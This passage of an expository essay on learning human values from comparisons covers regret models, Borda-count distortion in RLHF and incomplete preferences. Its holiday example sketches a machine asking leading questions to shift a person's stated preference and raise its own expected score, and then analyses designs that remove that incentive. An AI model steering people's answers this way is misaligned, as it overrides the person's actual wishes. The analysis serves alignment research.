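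If the only candidates are U and −U, the machine can choose between them once it knows, from some outside source, the right answer to a single comparison, for example that the human prefers a clean well to a poisoned one. It is harder to detect errors when the human answers reliably on most topics but reverses her preferences on a few.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people are "resource rational", meaning that they make good use of limited time and thinking power. A learner would expect certain kinds of mistakes and trust decisions more the longer the person had thought about them. They say this may avoid the problem. If it does, it is because it assumes from the start that people think in order to get what they want, which excludes the backwards planner. This assumption seems safe. Mindermann and Armstrong themselves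 observe that people constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so humans must already share assumptions of this kind.

### What people judge when they compare behaviour

Two plausible assumptions about the planner can still lead to different values. Algorithms that learn from comparisons of short stretches of behaviour usually assume that people add up the rewards in each stretch. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge each stretch by its regret instead. If V(s) is the most reward obtainable from state s onwards, the regret of a stretch from state s to state s′ is

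V(s) − (rewards collected + V(s′))

as long as the results of actions aren't random. Imagine a robot that loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal four steps away. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both collect −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be indifferent. But the regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 for the first stretch and −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4 for the second. With the logistic curve, the regret model predicts that people pick the first 98% of the time.

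In another of their examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with only a scrape. A person who prefers the second is judging how well each car is driven. A learner built on the assumption that she is adding up rewards will infer that she prefers scraping a wall to driving along unharmed.

If people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons of all possible stretches of behavior provably identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, even if people never make mistakes. If people instead add up rewards, error-free answers can leave the best policy undetermined, as they could for P2R. In a grid-world task with human participants, the regret model also predicted answers better than the reward-sum model and led to better policies.

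The regret model requires people to recognise good decisions, and they are less likely to do this when they know little about the task. Knox and colleagues also suspect that people can judge either the decision or its result, depending on their training and how the researcher asks. Buying a lottery ticket that wins, for example, is a bad decision with a good result. Knox and colleagues could check their model's predictions because their task had a known reward function, but there is no known reward function for a person's own values.

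### Questions that change the answer

A machine is planning a holiday for someone and assigns equal probability to her wanting the beach or the mountains. It can arrange a beach holiday worth 0.9 to a beach lover or a mountain holiday worth 0.4 to a mountain lover, and the wrong holiday is worth nothing. If it asks a neutral question and she answers truthfully, the holiday is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65 to her on average.

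The machine could also ask a leading question that gets 80% of mountain lovers to say "beach". Then 90% of all people say "beach". If the machine takes whatever she says as what she wants, it expects a score of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, so it asks the leading question. Judged by what she wanted before the question, the expected score is only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.49.

One might reply that a machine that asks the most informative questions has no reason to manipulate anyone. If it knows that 90% of people will say "beach" in answer to the leading question, that answer only raises the probability that she really wants the beach from 50% to 56%. The machine then expects 0.49 from the leading question and 0.65 from the neutral one, so it asks the neutral one. More generally, a learner that follows the rules of probability can't expect a line of questioning to move its beliefs in a particular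 direction, because it would already have adjusted them.

This reply works if the human had a preference before the machine asked, but she may not have. When the machine asks what she wants, it learns about her preferences, she learns about them too, and she may form new ones. These effects are hard to separate, and she needs to form new preferences because existing ones are often vague or in conflict. If she had never thought about holidays, her answer can't be evidence of an earlier preference. If the designers therefore tell the machine to treat her final answer as authoritative, it can look for a series of informative questions that ends with her endorsing something terrible. The reply also doesn't address the danger that a machine that is confident and wrong won't ask at all.

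Two definitions make the disagreement more precise. Let ρ(R | h) be the probability that a learning process gives to reward function R after a history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if ρ is the machine's belief about some fact that its actions can't change, such as what she wanted yesterday. A weaker condition is that the process is unriggable, meaning that the expected value of ρ(R | h) at the end is the same for every policy the machine might follow. A machine that takes answers at face value meets neither condition, since asking the leading question raises the expected probability of "beach" from 50% to 90%.

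An unriggable process can still be influenced. The machine could toss a coin and talk her into whichever holiday came up. The expected probability of "beach" would remain 50%, but her own preference would no longer affect the result.

The oracle model is uninfluenceable because U is fixed. To get the same property with a real person, designers could have the machine maximise the values it would have learned if it had asked questions in a fixed, harmless way. Its actual questions then couldn't change its target. The hard part is specifying a way of asking that reveals the person's values without changing them. *Maximal lotteries for value learning* suggests judging results by the utility function the person has at the start. The machine then has no motive to change her, but it also ignores the changes she makes herself, so the post proposes starting afresh every few days.

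### When thinking it over helps

Some changes that questions cause are good for the person. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, analyse what happens when someone splits an option into more specific versions that she hadn't distinguished before. They assume a reflection principle, under which the value she gives an option now equals the value she expects to give it, on average, after thinking it over. So she can't expect to like the option more, but she can expect to gain, because she will be able to pick the better version.

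Suppose her best option is a week by the sea, worth 0.60. On reflection, she might find that a surfing week and a hotel week are both worth 0.60, or that one is worth 0.90 and the other 0.30. If both cases are equally likely, the best version is worth (0.60 + 0.90)/2 = 0.75 on average, an expected gain of 0.15. London and Mohseni prove that the expected gain is always positive if she thinks the versions might differ in value. If reflection takes time and effort, and each round brings a smaller gain than the last, she should continue until the next round's expected gain no longer outweighs the time and effort it takes.

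They prove similar results for conflicts. An arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and at first think they can only divide it or fight over it. On reflection, the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so each can have what they value most. In a standard bargaining model, both sides gain on average if they might turn out to value the parts differently.

So a machine that asks "what do you want the orange for?" changes people's answers and helps them. The reflection principle offers a rough test for such questions. A leading question fails it because it predictably raises a person's opinion of one option. The test is incomplete because the principle is about what the person herself expects, and a machine that knows her well may foresee a shift that she can't. London and Mohseni also cover only changes that make her existing commitments more precise, not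 experiences that transform what she cares about.

Refinement also affects regret, because it lengthens the list of outcomes. A machine that books a week by the sea has no regret on the original list, but its regret on the refined list is 0.60 if it booked the version worth 0.30 when the other was worth 0.90.

### Many people behind one oracle

When many annotators supply the comparisons, developers usually fit one reward function to all the answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but is missing from the learner's data, such as who gave the answer.

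They found that fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to such data ranks outcomes by their Borda count, a voting score that here equals the share of its comparisons an outcome wins. Suppose 60% of people rank three outcomes x, y, z, the other 40% rank them y, z, x, and everyone answers accurately. If all pairs are equally common, x wins 60% of its comparisons. But y wins 40% of its comparisons against x and all of those against z, or 70% overall, so the learner picks y. Without z, the learner would pick x, even though everyone ranks z below y.

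Comparisons also give too much weight to a majority whose preferences are weaker than the minority's. Suppose 60% of people prefer x to y by 0.30 and 40% prefer y to x by 1.00. Under the Bradley–Terry model with s = 10, x wins 57% of the comparisons, although y is better by 0.22 on average.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad this can get. Everyone has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same s. The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any choice could achieve, divided by the average utility of the method's choice, in the worst case and with unlimited data. If each person answers only one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

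(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

for a long list of outcomes. Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this. The Borda count is worse, and its distortion is at most the square of the same number:

| s | Maximal lotteries | Upper bound for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

For large s, the Borda count's true distortion is at least about s, or roughly twice the optimum.

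The proof constructs a case with one good outcome and many poor ones. With s = 10, suppose 4.8% of people give one special outcome a utility of 1 and everything else 0, while the rest give the special outcome 0 and everything else 0.01. The minority almost always picks the special outcome, and the majority picks it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, so every outcome wins exactly half its comparisons. No learner can tell which outcome is special, even though its average utility is 0.048 and each of the others averages 0.0095.

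A large ratio need not mean a large regret. The regret here is below 0.04 because all the average utilities are tiny. But if the majority's 0.01 rises to 0.25, and the minority grows to 46% so that everything still ties, the regret is 0.32 and the ratio is still 3.4.

Random errors help here too, because they reveal how much better one outcome is than another. Ann's robot bought the basket because it compared exact outcomes. If getting ten fruits she likes is worth 1 and getting one is worth 0.1, and the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with s = 10, the basket wins only 49% of the time against ten apples, so the maximal lottery no longer picks it for certain.

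Developers also limit how far training may move a model from the original one, and this can make the distortion of ordinary RLHF grow exponentially with s. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three responses. Most people love z and find x slightly better than y, but the original model almost never produces z, so the limit effectively leaves only x and y. If nearly all comparisons involve z, the scores of x and y depend mostly on how often each one beats z. With s = 10, one person in 1,000 who loves only y can then put y ahead, even though x has about 100 times the average utility of y if it is worth 0.1 to everyone else. Nash Learning from Human Feedback, a training method based on maximal lotteries, keeps the guarantee of 5.0 even under this limit.

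Asking each person several questions might help, because the learner could infer a person's group from the pattern in their answers. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the same lower bound applies to any method that gives little weight to an outcome that loses to every other outcome, as most well-regarded voting rules do.

### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether an AI system should satisfy preferences at all, which all of these repairs assume. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty and health, that a bare comparison leaves out. If someone prefers one reply to another, the comparison doesn't show whether she chose it because it was honest or because it was short, so the system can't predict how she would judge a new case.

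They also argue that some choices have no answer. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. One can test this by adding €100 to one option. If the two were equally good, the money would decide the choice, but she may still be unable to choose. H returns 0 for both orders of the original question, so the learner records a tie. No utility function fits both that tie and her inability to choose once the €100 is added.

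Such gaps in a person's preferences aren't obviously irrational. The woman with the three flats would lose €600 every time she went round the circle, but someone with gaps can avoid such losses by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down.

Preferences also change, and sometimes they adapt to oppressive circumstances. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a machine should follow standards that suit its role and that the affected people have agreed on. For example, a good assistant would let a person make her own hard choices but refuse to help her hurt someone in anger.

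Defenders of the oracle model can reasonably represent a person with gaps in their preferences by a set of utility functions, and count x as better than y only if every function in the set agrees. Minimax regret already works with such sets. But the set no longer shrinks to a single function, so the bound on regret may stay high. It would stay high for the emigrant, and the machine could use this as a signal to leave the decision to her.

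Comparisons can also be used to learn a standard rather than a person's own preferences. For example, a person can judge which of two replies better fits the role of a careful assistant. U then measures how well a reply fits that role, and the theorems are unchanged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that RLHF already works much like this in practice, because annotators judge whether replies are helpful, harmless or truthful, not what they would like for themselves. They also accept that a single reward function is adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade off their values.

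The earlier difficulties remain, because people's judgements about standards can still form cycles, shift with the wording of the question and differ between people. The oracle model also doesn't specify what to ask or whom to ask. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The copyright holders, asked whether such a model is acceptable, might well say no. Each group's answers could fit a utility function perfectly, and a learner could find either function with few questions and no regret.
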